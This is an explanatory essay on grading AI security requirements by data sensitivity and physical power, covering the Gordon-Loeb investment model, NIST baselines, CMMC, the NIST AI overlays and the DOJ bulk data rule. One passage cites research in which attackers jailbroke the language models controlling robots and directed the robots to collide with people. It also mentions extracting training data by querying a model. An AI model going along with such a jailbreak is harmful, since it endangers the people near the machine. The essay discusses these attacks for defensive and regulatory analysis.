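# Scaling the security requirements of AI systems to the value of their data and to their physical power

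## What it means to scale security to value and physical power

Graded security means requiring stronger protection for things whose theft, corruption or misuse would do more harm. Governments apply it to secret documents and nuclear material, and newer rules apply it to personal data, drones, cars and factory equipment. These rules sort the things they cover into grades and set stricter obligations, called graded requirements, for each higher grade. AI systems are harder to grade because they can do harm through the information they hold, the machines they move, or both.

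A hospital chatbot holds valuable data, including patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and conversations. An intruder can copy and publish those records, and no later repair makes them private again. A warehouse robot that carries boxes may store no data, but it has physical power, and an intruder who controls its motors can drive a heavy machine into a worker. The harm can also spread beyond the machine. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who reprograms a medicine warehouse's labelling and picking system, so that the wrong drugs go into correctly labelled containers on an industrial scale before anyone notices.

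A rule that graded systems only by their data would put this robot in its lowest grade, and one that graded them only by physical power would put the chatbot there, so a set of rules for both needs two scales. One scale measures the sensitivity and amount of the data that a system sends or keeps. The other measures physical capacity, meaning what a machine could do to people or property if someone misdirected it, given its energy, force, mobility, dexterity and tools.

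Few real systems rate zero on either scale. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) points out that mobile robots carry many sensors into places a fixed camera cannot reach, and that commercial robots have disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. A robot that stores nothing may still stream video of everyone on the warehouse floor, so the data scale has to count what a system sends as well as what it stores.

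### The vocabulary

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the patient records, the robot or the goods it handles. A threat is a person, group or event that might harm the asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that would allow that harm. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, define threat as the probability that someone attempts a breach, and vulnerability as the probability that the attempt succeeds if the owner adds no protection. A control is a single protective measure, such as encryption, a locked room or a log of who opened which file. A grade's baseline is the fixed set of controls it requires.

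Controls protect confidentiality (data stay secret), integrity (data and commands stay unaltered), and availability (the system stays usable). For the chatbot, a leak of the records breaks confidentiality, a false entry under a patient's allergies breaks integrity, and an attack that locks the hospital out breaks availability. For the robot, integrity matters most, because a forged command can injure someone, while a stopped robot usually causes only a delay. The three properties can also conflict. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which keeps data perfectly secret but is useless to its owner.

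Cybersecurity protects against attacks through software and networks, while physical security uses walls, locks and guards to stop people who turn up in person. These terms describe how an attacker gets in, whereas the two scales above describe the harm that follows. Either kind of attack can cause either kind of harm. For example, a burglar can carry the chatbot's disks out of the building, and a hacker on another continent can make the robot swing its arm.

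Security also differs from safety, which deals with accidents rather than with an adversary who wants to cause harm. Perlo and colleagues illustrate the accidental side with a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not account for the glass sliding. On the malicious side, they cite research in which robots inherited the weaknesses of the language models that control them. Attackers could jailbreak the model, or talk it past its safeguards, and direct the robot to collide with people. The injury may be the same in both cases, but its expected frequency differs, because engineers can estimate how often faults recur, while an adversary picks the worst moment and repeats whatever works. The two kinds of harm also need different controls. A software emergency stop may handle a fault well but fail against an intruder who has taken over that software, so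 the World Economic Forum's article calls for mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI.

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a machine, such as a robot, drone or self-driving vehicle. Perlo and colleagues place it between classical industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and chatbots or virtual assistants, which may have autonomy but no body. The World Economic Forum's article instead uses "physical AI" for the whole field and "embodied AI" for the intelligence that a body gains by interacting with its surroundings. The broader sense is more useful for security, because attackers can target a machine regardless of how it learned to move.

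### Why protection should rise with the possible loss

Gordon and Loeb's model is the standard tool for thinking about how much more protection valuable things deserve. In the model, a firm owns one set of information and decides once how much extra to spend on protecting it. The firm knows the vulnerability *v* and the loss *L*, which is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The figures below treat an attempt as certain, so *L* is simply the damage.

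Spending on security lowers the probability of a breach, with diminishing returns. Gordon and Loeb study two families of curves for this relationship. In the simplest form of one, spending *z* dollars lowers a firm's breach probability from *v* to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. With *a* = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability, and halving it again takes another $200,000.

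The firm wants the smallest total of expected loss and spending, *vL*/(*az* + 1) + *z*. One more dollar is worth spending as long as it removes more than a dollar of expected loss. At the point where it removes exactly one dollar, *az* + 1 equals the square root of *avL*, and so

best spending = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

or nothing at all, when the result is negative. For a vulnerability of 0.5, an even chance that an attempt succeeds, the formula gives these amounts:

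| Loss from a breach | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Breach probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $1 million | about $124,000 | 25% | 22% |
| $10 million | about $607,000 | 12% | 7% |
| $100 million | about $2.1 million | 4% | 2% |

At a loss of $100,000, the first dollar of protection would save only fifty cents, so the firm does better to accept the risk. Protection becomes worth buying once the loss passes $200,000, and for large losses the best amount to spend grows roughly with the square root of the loss. That amount rises about fivefold when the loss goes from $1 million to $10 million, but only about three and a half times when it goes from $10 million to $100 million. This is the economic case for a graded requirement, including a lowest step where the right amount of additional protection can be none.

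The result depends on what counts as one asset. Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, each of which could do $100,000 of damage. Applied to each robot separately, the formula gives an optimal spend of zero. But if all the robots take updates from one server, a single malicious update could reach the whole fleet (a common-mode compromise), and the potential loss is $1 billion. With the same values of *a* and *v*, the formula justifies spending about $7 million to protect that server. Gordon and Loeb leave out the case where one investment protects many assets whose risks are linked, so a regulator who uses their reasoning has to decide first what counts as one asset.

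The formula is not specific to information. Gordon and Loeb say it could guide the protection of other assets, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses one of their functions, with a different motivation, for the safety-related costs of AI systems.

The model also shows why a grade should follow the possible harm more closely than the weakness of the system. Under all the curves that Gordon and Loeb allow, the best spending rises with the loss, but it does not always rise with the vulnerability. In their second family of curves, where the breach probability is *v* raised to the power *az* + 1, very exposed assets are so expensive to defend that the money achieves little. With a loss of $400,000 and the same *a*, the best spending is zero when the vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's example is a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which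 can leak from so many places that guarding it is hopeless.

A firm can also reduce the loss that a breach would cause. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, adapts the Gordon-Loeb approach to companies that deploy AI. The loss grows with how widely the company uses the system and with the data access and authority the system has. Monitoring lowers the chance of a breach, while separating databases and narrowing permissions limits the damage. Choi finds that where firms have not limited the damage in these ways, an improvement in the AI can lead a firm facing high losses to deploy less of it, because the added exposure outweighs the added productivity. Choi assumes that more capable AI comes with more access at firms with immature controls, and does not claim that this holds everywhere. Even where it does not hold, a hospital that deletes old conversations or a warehouse that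 fits weaker motors reduces *L* and so qualifies for a lower grade.

### The one-over-e bound

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their families of curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the family used in the table, the limit is 25%, which the firm reaches only when *avL* equals 4. The limit is often a poor guide to the right amount, which is only 4% of the expected loss in the table's last row.

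Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds for every reasonable curve. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending, which means that each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by a percentage that never grows. He expects such curves when a firm chooses among independent protections, because an attacker must get past each one and the probabilities of doing so multiply. A sensible firm buys the most effective protection per dollar first, so the percentage cuts shrink as it spends more.

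The 37% bound fails when the last dollars spent on security achieve the largest percentage cuts in vulnerability. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves of this kind, in which a finite sum removes the vulnerability completely. The best spending can then come close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% without a technical condition on the curve's smoothness. Disconnecting a machine from every outside network can follow such a curve, since it may be expensive, do little when half finished, and end a whole class of attack once complete. Fixed costs also weaken the bound, because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security staff and systems and can add protection in small amounts. A regulator can therefore use 37% as a first check on whether a baseline is out of proportion, provided that the expected loss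 includes everyone's losses.

### Harm to third parties

The case for law begins with that proviso. A firm that follows the formula counts only its own loss, but a breach often harms other people more than the firm. Suppose a breach of the hospital chatbot does $10 million of damage. The operator bears a tenth of it through lost business and repair costs, and patients bear the rest. The operator's *L* is then $1 million, so it spends about $124,000, which is the right amount if only its own losses count.

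Spending $124,000 is far too little when everyone's losses are counted. It leaves a 22% probability of a breach and expected damage of about $2.2 million. Spending $607,000, the amount the full loss justifies, lowers the probability to 7% and the expected damage to about $0.7 million. The additional $483,000 would prevent about $1.5 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to patients who had no say in the budget. If the operator bore 2% of the damage or less, it would spend nothing.

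The same reasoning applies to the robot, whose victims may be a contractor's employees or patients who swallow the wrong pills. A legislator can close the gap by making the operator pay for all the damage, which brings its *L* back to $10 million. That works less well when victims cannot trace their harm to a particular breach, or when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. A graded requirement avoids both problems by prescribing the protection directly, but the regulator must then guess what the firm would have calculated. Gordon and Loeb left effects on others out of their model, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later extension in which the loss includes costs to other organisations and individuals as well as the firm's own.

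Weak protection on one computer can also put others at risk. Lelarge models a network in which an infected computer can infect others, so anyone who buys protection makes everyone a little safer but gets only part of the benefit. In his model, the owners' security choices always fall short of what would be best for the network as a whole.

Bono (2026) makes an opposing argument in *The Adversarial Discount*. He argues that when an attacker picks the victim with the best mix of weakness and value, a firm that strengthens its own defences partly diverts the attacker to other firms. Firms may then spend too much on private protection, each trying to be a worse target than the others, and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps all of them. Bono presents this as a conjecture that extends his formal model, and he has not proved it for many defenders.

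Much depends on whether an attack spreads or is targeted, and a single rule will have to deal with both kinds. Bono's objection is strongest against a rule that requires firms to outspend one another, and it supports duties to report attacks and share warnings. It is weaker against the chatbot example, where the operator's neglect harms its own patients. Even a diverted attacker does less harm if the rule holds other operators with equally sensitive data to the same baseline.

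### Where the calculation runs out

The figures in the table depend on inputs that nobody knows. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of a threat or a vulnerability, and the productivity of a dollar, *a*, is at least as hard to estimate. Small errors in *a* would not matter much, but errors of a factor of ten are easy to make. If *a* is ten times higher, the best spending for the $10 million loss falls from about $607,000 to $214,000. If *a* is ten times lower, the best spending rises to $1.2 million for that loss and falls to zero for the $1 million loss.

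One way to scale security to value is to use coarse categories. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hypothetical appliance maker that sorts its databases into a grid of five sizes of loss, from $20 million to $100 million, and four probabilities of breach, from 20% to 80%. The company adds protection to each cell a million dollars at a time and stops when the next million would save less than a million. No cell receives more than $4 million. The databases most likely to be breached do not get the most, because the example assumes that the first dollars are most effective on those databases. The cells resemble the grades in a small graded regime. Coarse categories suit rough estimates, because an official who cannot tell a $9 million loss from an $11 million one can usually tell either from $100,000.

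Some losses cannot easily be expressed in dollars. Gordon and Loeb limit their model to finite losses below a certain size and say it is not intended for national assets or catastrophes. They assume a risk-neutral firm, indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million. Few people are indifferent when the larger loss would ruin them, and hardly anyone reasons this way about a death on a warehouse floor or the exposure of a patient's psychiatric history. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more than their formula recommends. The formula therefore recommends too little spending for the gravest harms, and legislators have to use judgment to decide how much security to require.

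The most damaging assumption is that attackers do not respond to defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) gives the attacker a budget as well. In its model, the attacker pays for each attempt, tries as often as the prize makes worthwhile, and gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls too low. The paper's example uses a vulnerability of 0.75, a loss and a prize of 10 units each, and a cost of one unit for each unit of effort on either side. Under the original formula, the defender should spend 1.7 units. The attacker then makes three or four attempts and gets in 69% of the time, so the defender's total cost, spending plus expected loss, is about 8.6 units. If the defender instead spends 6.9 units, the chance of success per attempt falls below 10%, the attacker does not try, and the total cost is 6.9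 units. This better choice requires four times as much spending, about 92% of the expected loss from a single attempt, which is far above the 37% ceiling.

Results like this support specifying which adversary a system must withstand, so some schemes rank attackers into tiers by skill, money and access. Half of an adequate defence against a given adversary may be worth much less than half the price of the full defence.

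Attackers also change over time. Gordon and Loeb model a firm that decides once how much to invest against a constant threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes part of this by letting attacks arrive in bursts. In Bono's model, attackers' investment in AI also makes the defender's tools less effective, so *a* in effect falls as attackers learn what they face. The more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains from learning to evade it. Defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws in their own systems, but Bono expects this to narrow the gap without closing it, because defenders have to test and install patches without stopping the business and attackers have no such constraint. How quickly attackers improve is unknown. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*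 (2026) makes this rate the main driver of its model of security investment and lists estimating it as an open problem. A baseline that matched the possible loss when a regulator wrote it can therefore fall short a few years later, even if the chatbot holds the same records and the robot lifts the same boxes.

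## Grading by how sensitive the data is

US federal agencies have graded their unclassified computer systems by the data in them since 2004. Congress ordered the scheme in 2002, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it in three parts. FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), sets out how agencies rate their information. FIPS 200, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), turns those ratings into one grade for the whole system. SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), lists the baseline security controls for each grade. The scheme also binds contractors that run systems for an agency, and the law provides for no waivers. Classified information and national security systems have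 their own rules.

### Rating each type of information

An agency starts by listing the types of information on a system, such as medical, financial or investigative records. For each type, it rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. FIPS 199 defines low as a limited adverse effect, moderate as a serious one, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. NIST rates harm to people as high rather than moderate if it involves loss of life or serious life-threatening injury. It distinguishes minor, significant and major financial losses but gives no dollar amounts, so officials decide what counts as major for their own agency.

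The ratings cover harm to individuals as well as to the agency, so they include the losses that a firm following Gordon and Loeb's formula would leave out. They don't account for how likely a breach is. Agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities later, when they assess risk. That order fits Gordon and Loeb's model, in which the possible loss is a more reliable guide to spending than the likelihood of a breach.

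NIST publishes a catalogue of federal information types with a provisional rating for each, so officials do not have to rate everything from scratch. Agencies adjust these ratings to their own circumstances. NIST began revising the catalogue with a working draft, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024).

Suppose that a benefits agency runs an AI assistant for claimants and caseworkers. The assistant reads claim files, answers questions about them, and stores past conversations so that it can refer back to them. The agency might rate its information like this:

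| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published eligibility rules | not applicable | moderate | low |
| Claim files (diagnoses, income, bank details) | moderate | moderate | low |
| Stored conversations | moderate | low | low |
| **Whole system** | **moderate** | **moderate** | **low** |

The eligibility rules are public, so they can't be leaked, but a forged rule could lead the assistant to turn away people who qualify. A leaked claim file could expose someone to fraud or cause them to lose a job, and an altered bank account number would send the payment to a thief. Both harms are serious, but neither would normally threaten a life. The availability rating is low because caseworkers can use the original files during an outage. If the agency came to depend on the assistant to pay people on time, that rating would have to rise.

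The assistant also holds passwords and keys that let it query the claims database. FIPS 199 requires such system information to be protected at the level of the most sensitive user information on the system, so the passwords and keys rate at least as high as the claim files. The need to protect system information is also why a whole system can never rate "not applicable" for confidentiality, even when all its content is public.

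### From ratings to one grade

The last row of the table follows from a rule called the high-water mark. For each of the three properties, the system takes the highest rating that any information type has. FIPS 200 then applies the same rule again across the three properties:

system grade = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The assistant's ratings are moderate, moderate and low, so it is a moderate-impact system. Any high rating in the table would make it a high-impact system.

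NIST uses the rule because the three properties depend on one another, so a failure of one usually leads to a failure of the others. An intruder who copies the assistant's database keys has broken confidentiality and can then use the keys to change bank details or delete files. Averaging the ratings would hide this dependence.

A system's grade determines its baseline of security controls. According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally, the low baseline has 149 items, the moderate baseline 287 and the high baseline 370, counting both controls and the enhancements that strengthen them. These counts are only a rough guide to strength, since a written policy counts as much as an encryption system. Still, the largest increase is from low to moderate. In the access control family, for example, the count rises from 11 to 39, then only to 46 in the high baseline.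 NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged when it updated the wider catalogue of controls in August 2025.

Every baseline requires an agency to manage accounts and enforce access rules, which keeps strangers out. Only the moderate and high baselines require least privilege, meaning that each user or program gets no more access than its task needs. The benefits assistant, for example, could open only the file of the claimant it is serving. The same two baselines require information flow enforcement, which controls where data may go, such as whether claim files may be sent to an outside company's model. Only the high baseline requires the agency to watch accounts for unusual use, such as a caseworker's account that opens thousands of files overnight. It also requires checks to stop anyone from getting data past the flow rules by encrypting it.

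The three baselines leave out some measures that would suit the assistant. SP 800-53B lists one control that restricts access to specific types of information and another that requires two people to approve an action, but it assigns neither to any grade, so an agency that wants them has to add them itself. A separate privacy baseline, with 96 items in the same tally, applies to federal systems at every grade.

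### Adjusting the baseline

NIST treats a baseline as a starting point for the agency to tailor. The assistant inherits some controls, such as the guards and locks of a shared data centre. Others contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how long an account may go unused before the system disables it. If a control is unworkable, the agency can substitute another that gives comparable protection. NIST's example is extra physical security in place of an automatic screen lock on a system that people must operate in real time.

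Tailoring also reduces the effect of the high-water mark. SP 800-53B lists 56 controls and enhancements that support only one of the three properties, and an agency may reduce these to match that property's own rating. Of the 56, 39 support only availability, 10 only confidentiality and 7 only integrity, so a system that rates high only on confidentiality gets much more relief than one that rates high only on availability. Since the benefits assistant rates low for availability, the agency can drop the requirement to coordinate its contingency plan with related plans, which appears in the moderate baseline but not the low one. It must first show through a risk assessment that the change is justified and does not weaken protection for security-relevant information.

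An agency cannot remove a control that a law requires, and it must record its reason for every other removal and have a responsible official approve it. An agency can also add controls when tailoring, and it probably should for the benefits assistant. NIST states that the baselines, including the high one, do not address insider threats, such as a caseworker who sells claimants' addresses, or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The US method therefore grades the possible harm without specifying an attacker tier, which is a weakness if attackers respond to defences as they do in Ebel and Mitra's model.

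### CMMC: grading contractors by the label on the data

The US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, grades its suppliers differently. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that hold the department's unclassified information. *About CMMC* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) describes it as a way to assess whether contractors comply with existing safeguarding rules. A company's level depends mainly on the kind of government data its contract involves, so the company does not rate its own information.

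| Level | Data | Requirements | Who assesses | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, such as non-public details of an order | 15 | The contractor | November 2025 |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as sensitive technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract | November 2025 for self-assessment, November 2026 for private assessors |
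| 3 | Controlled unclassified information in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 | The department's own assessors | November 2027 |

CMMC is simpler to apply than the federal method, because a supplier's contract states its level and the supplier doesn't have to judge whether a loss would be serious or severe. But its scale is coarser. The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from a NIST catalogue for protecting confidentiality, so a drawing that could bring down an aircraft if secretly altered is at the same level as one that would only embarrass its owner if leaked. CMMC does address strong attackers, because the 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a supplement that NIST wrote to defend against advanced persistent threats.

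The phase-in is now uncertain. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relies mainly on self-assessment, in which contractors upload their scores to a government database and affirm that they comply. Phase 2 was due on November 10, 2026. Mojave Research's *CMMC Phase 2 Countdown* (2026) reports that the department then intends to make a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor a condition of award for applicable contracts. Purdue MEP, a university programme that advises manufacturers, expects that condition in many contracts, and the security firm TorchSec (2026) puts full implementation in November 2028. However, SecurityMetrics, a company that sells compliance services, reports that Phase 2 was on hold as of July 2026. That is one vendor's statement, and it is unclear whether Phase 2 will begin on schedule.

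The difference between the phases matters because Level 2 requires most of the protective work. Until private assessors check compliance, the department depends on each company's own account of whether it meets all 110 requirements. If a company lets an AI assistant read controlled drawings, its Level 2 obligations also cover the assistant, even if the assistant's makers didn't design it for defence work.

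### What NIST is adding for AI

NIST's baselines assume general-purpose, networked computers with many users. They contain little about attacks particular to AI, such as corrupting a model's training data or extracting that data by querying the model. NIST is trying to fill the gap with overlays, which are sets of controls adapted to a particular technology or use. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project, abbreviated COSAiS, in August 2025.

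NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five uses that NIST plans to cover with overlays: generative AI, which produces text or images; predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or sorts cases; single AI agents, which make decisions and act with limited human supervision; groups of agents that act together; and the work of AI developers. The benefits assistant would come under the generative overlay. If the agency let it approve claims as well as discuss them, the overlay for agents would apply too, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in such cases.

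None of the five overlays in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* was complete in October 2026. The project page, updated on October 20, has draft text only for predictive AI, an annotated outline from January. It has no drafts for generative AI, single agents, multiple agents or developers. NIST renamed the project COSIS in the same update, because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents.

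NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST (2026) postponed the draft to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. The outline groups the five uses into four volumes, with single and multiple agents, which act with the least supervision, together in the last one.

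The outline gives 11 sample controls and enhancements for an overlay, of which five are already in the moderate baseline and six are additions. One of the five is least privilege, which NIST extends to AI agents and other software. NIST suggests giving each training process and model service its own identity, with access only to the datasets it needs. The additions include a measure against exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. For a deployed model, that covers attempts to extract the training data through ordinary use. NIST warns that attackers who already know part of a record can extract more of it, and it proposes testing for this more often when the data are more sensitive.

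The overlays have two limitations as graded requirements. They are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful. The outline also assumes that every AI system is moderate-impact and already has the moderate baseline in place, so it doesn't set stricter AI-specific controls for high-impact systems than for moderate ones. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption and expects to revisit it.

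### Where the method breaks

One message can raise the benefits assistant's grade. Suppose a claimant who has fled a violent partner types her refuge's address into the chat, and the assistant stores it. A leak could now lead to her death, so the confidentiality rating of stored conversations becomes high under FIPS 199. Under the high-water mark rule, that rating applies to the entire assistant, including the part that only explains opening hours, and the baseline grows from 287 items to 370.

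Applying the rule here is defensible, because the address and the opening hours share a server and a set of keys. But almost any system that lets people type freely will eventually collect sensitive data like this address. If agencies take that possibility seriously, nearly every chatbot becomes high-impact, and they can no longer use the grade to tell which systems need the most attention. Officials also have a reason to grade too high, since they are held responsible for leaks but seldom for unnecessary controls. Budget pressure pushes them to grade too low, and because FIPS 199 has no numerical test, either error is hard to prove. Over-labelling has a similar effect in CMMC, where one document wrongly marked as controlled can raise the number of requirements a supplier must meet from 15 to 110.

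An agency can reduce the problem by changing the system instead of arguing about the rating. It can delete conversations when a claim closes, block the assistant from storing addresses, or handle protected claimants on a separate system with its own grade. Each option keeps the high baseline for the data that need it but makes the assistant less useful. An address filter will also miss some addresses.

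Inference is harder to deal with because the sensitive fact may not be among the information types that were rated. FIPS 199 has agencies rate the information types resident on a system, but a model can work out something new from inputs that each rate low. The assistant might conclude that a claimant is pregnant from her appointment times, a request to avoid stairs and a question about parental leave, and store that conclusion in its memory. One of the two uses in NIST's outline similarly takes job applicants' résumés and predicts how well each person will do. That prediction is new information about the applicant, and its exposure or corruption could do a different kind of harm than exposure or corruption of the résumé.

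One fix is to list a model's conclusions as an information type and rate them separately. This works for the hiring model, whose output is known in advance, but less well for a general assistant, because nobody can list everything it might infer. A more capable model will also infer more from the same files, so a software update can make a once-correct rating too low even if the agency has collected no new data. Large amounts of data add to the problem, and one response is to set numeric thresholds for the amount.

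Access is also harder to control when a model learns from data of several grades. Ordinary access control works because files are separate, so a system can let a caseworker open one file but not another. Training blends the files into the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and no permission setting can lock the part that came from a particular file. If the agency trains its assistant on both public rules and psychiatric reports, anyone who can question the assistant may be able to extract pieces of the reports.

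The high-water mark grades the model by the most sensitive data in its training set. This is safe but expensive, because every copy of the model and every service that uses it inherits the grade. The agency could instead keep sensitive files out of training and have the assistant look them up when needed, under the permissions of the person asking. Access controls then work as usual unless the assistant writes what it has read into a memory that other users share. NIST's outline proposes further controls, including differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. This makes extraction less likely but reduces accuracy, and the outline gives no rule for how much noise would justify a lower grade.

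FIPS 199 also does not account for what a program does. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that running programs need protection too, but for simplicity it leaves them out of the rating and assumes that the information types already represent the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll database but much weaker for an AI system that controls a machine, where the worst case may depend on the strength of a motor and on who is standing next to it.

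The method can account for physical harm, but only by rating the information involved. FIPS 199 gives the example of a control system that distributes electric power to a large military installation. Its sensor readings rate "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, because false or missing readings could have severe effects. The system is therefore correctly rated high-impact, but it receives the same label and the same 370-item baseline as an accounting system whose corruption would cause a major financial loss. The label does not show whether anyone could die, how many people are in danger, or how quickly an operator would have to intervene.

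Grading by data sensitivity may give the wrong result for some AI-controlled machines. FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. When attackers jailbreak a robot's language model, as in the research that Perlo and colleagues cite, the robot can do harm while its sensor readings and stored files remain intact. An agency that lists only a warehouse robot's maps and stock records could honestly rate all of them low or moderate.

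The January outline shows how this can happen. Its other use case is predictive maintenance, in which a model analyses sensor data, forecasts equipment failures and issues work orders automatically. The outline assumes a moderate rating, which under FIPS 199 excludes loss of life. That may be right for office air conditioning, but failing to forecast a fault in a crane or an aircraft engine could kill someone, so a moderate rating would be too low by the standard's definition. SP 800-53B lets agencies tailor the baseline for machines and sensors, and drop a control that would endanger people, but it includes no way to measure how dangerous the machine is, which is where a rating for physical harm has to begin.

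## Grading by how much data is sent and kept

Officials who rate information under FIPS 199 have no rule for how much the number of records should matter. The US Justice Department's Data Security Program uses fixed numerical thresholds. It limits how Americans may share sensitive personal data with six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (WashU, 2025). The final rule, Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), appeared in January 2025 and was still in the federal code in July 2026, as Part 202 of Title 28 (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*).

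### Bulk thresholds by type of data

The rule covers deals that give a country of concern, or a "covered person" such as a company based there, access to Americans' data. Most duties apply only to "bulk" data, which is defined by the number of people whose data were involved at any point in the preceding 12 months (CustomsMobile, *§ 202.205*). L&E Global's *The DOJ Bulk Data Transfer Rule*, a law-firm summary, gives the threshold for health data, and Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) gives the threshold for ordinary identifiers.

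| Type of data | Bulk when it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other 'omic data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people |

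Every threshold is a power of ten. If the smallest bulk dataset of each type is equally worrying, one person's genome counts as much as ten people's fingerprints, a hundred people's health records or a thousand people's names and device numbers. The order roughly follows how long the harm lasts, since a person can replace a phone but not a genome. A genome also reveals facts about relatives.

A dataset that mixes types of data is subject to the lowest threshold among them, much as the high-water mark applies the highest rating. Suppose the hospital chatbot holds health data on 8,000 patients, below the threshold of 10,000. If the hospital adds voice recognition and enrols those patients' voice prints, the threshold drops to 1,000 and the dataset becomes bulk.

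Above the threshold, the rule prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person, as well as nearly every deal that gives such a person access to bulk human 'omic data. It restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements, allowing them if the American side meets a set of security requirements. Privacy World notes that the thresholds do not apply to "government-related data", so the rule covers transfers of that data whatever their size.

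### What a restricted deal requires

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, wrote the requirements in January 2025. Some of them resemble NIST's baselines. A company must keep an inventory of its systems, name someone responsible for security, fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep access logs.

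The remaining requirements deal with the data. The company must combine measures such as collecting less data, masking it, encrypting it and limiting access, so that the covered person cannot reach identifiable data or data that common tools could decrypt. If it relies on encryption, it must keep the keys apart from the data and outside the countries of concern. These conditions are needed because the adversary is, unusually, a business partner with a contract and perhaps a login, and controls that only keep strangers out would not stop it.

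Suppose the hospital hires a Chinese company to maintain its chatbot, and the company's engineers could read the logs of 12,000 patients. The deal is restricted, but the hospital can comply by encrypting the logs with keys the engineers do not hold while they work on the software. A smaller hospital with 9,000 patients could give the same engineers full access without meeting any of CISA's requirements, although health-privacy law would still apply.

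Encrypting the logs does not reduce the number of patients counted. WashU warns that the rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, so a control can satisfy a graded requirement without lowering the grade. This is sensible where the adversary is a government, which may later obtain a key or match "anonymous" records against other files. But it also weakens a company's incentive to strip out names before sharing data, because doing so does not change its legal status.

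### Payment cards and the GDPR

Card companies use transaction volume to decide how a merchant must prove its security. All merchants that take cards must meet the same standard, PCI DSS. Under Visa's long-standing scheme, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year is at Level 1 and needs a formal annual assessment. Level 2 covers merchants with 1 million to 6 million transactions, Level 3 those with 20,000 to 1 million online transactions, and Level 4 smaller merchants. Merchants below Level 1 can generally assess themselves with a questionnaire. Visa may also move a merchant to Level 1 after a breach.

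The number of transactions a merchant handles each year determines how closely others check it, but much of the work it has to do depends on the data it stores. Regardless of transaction volume, no merchant may keep a card's printed security code after the bank has approved the payment, even in encrypted form. A merchant that hands payments to an outside processor and stores no card numbers has far fewer controls to meet. Under the same approach, a village clinic would have to encrypt its chatbot's logs just as a national hospital chain would, but it would not need an outside audit.

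The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists factors for deciding how much security data needs, but sets no numeric thresholds for them. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include health data, genetic data, data revealing religious beliefs or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk". An organisation must consider current technology, cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The article gives encryption and regular testing as examples of security measures, and it covers both transmitted and stored data.

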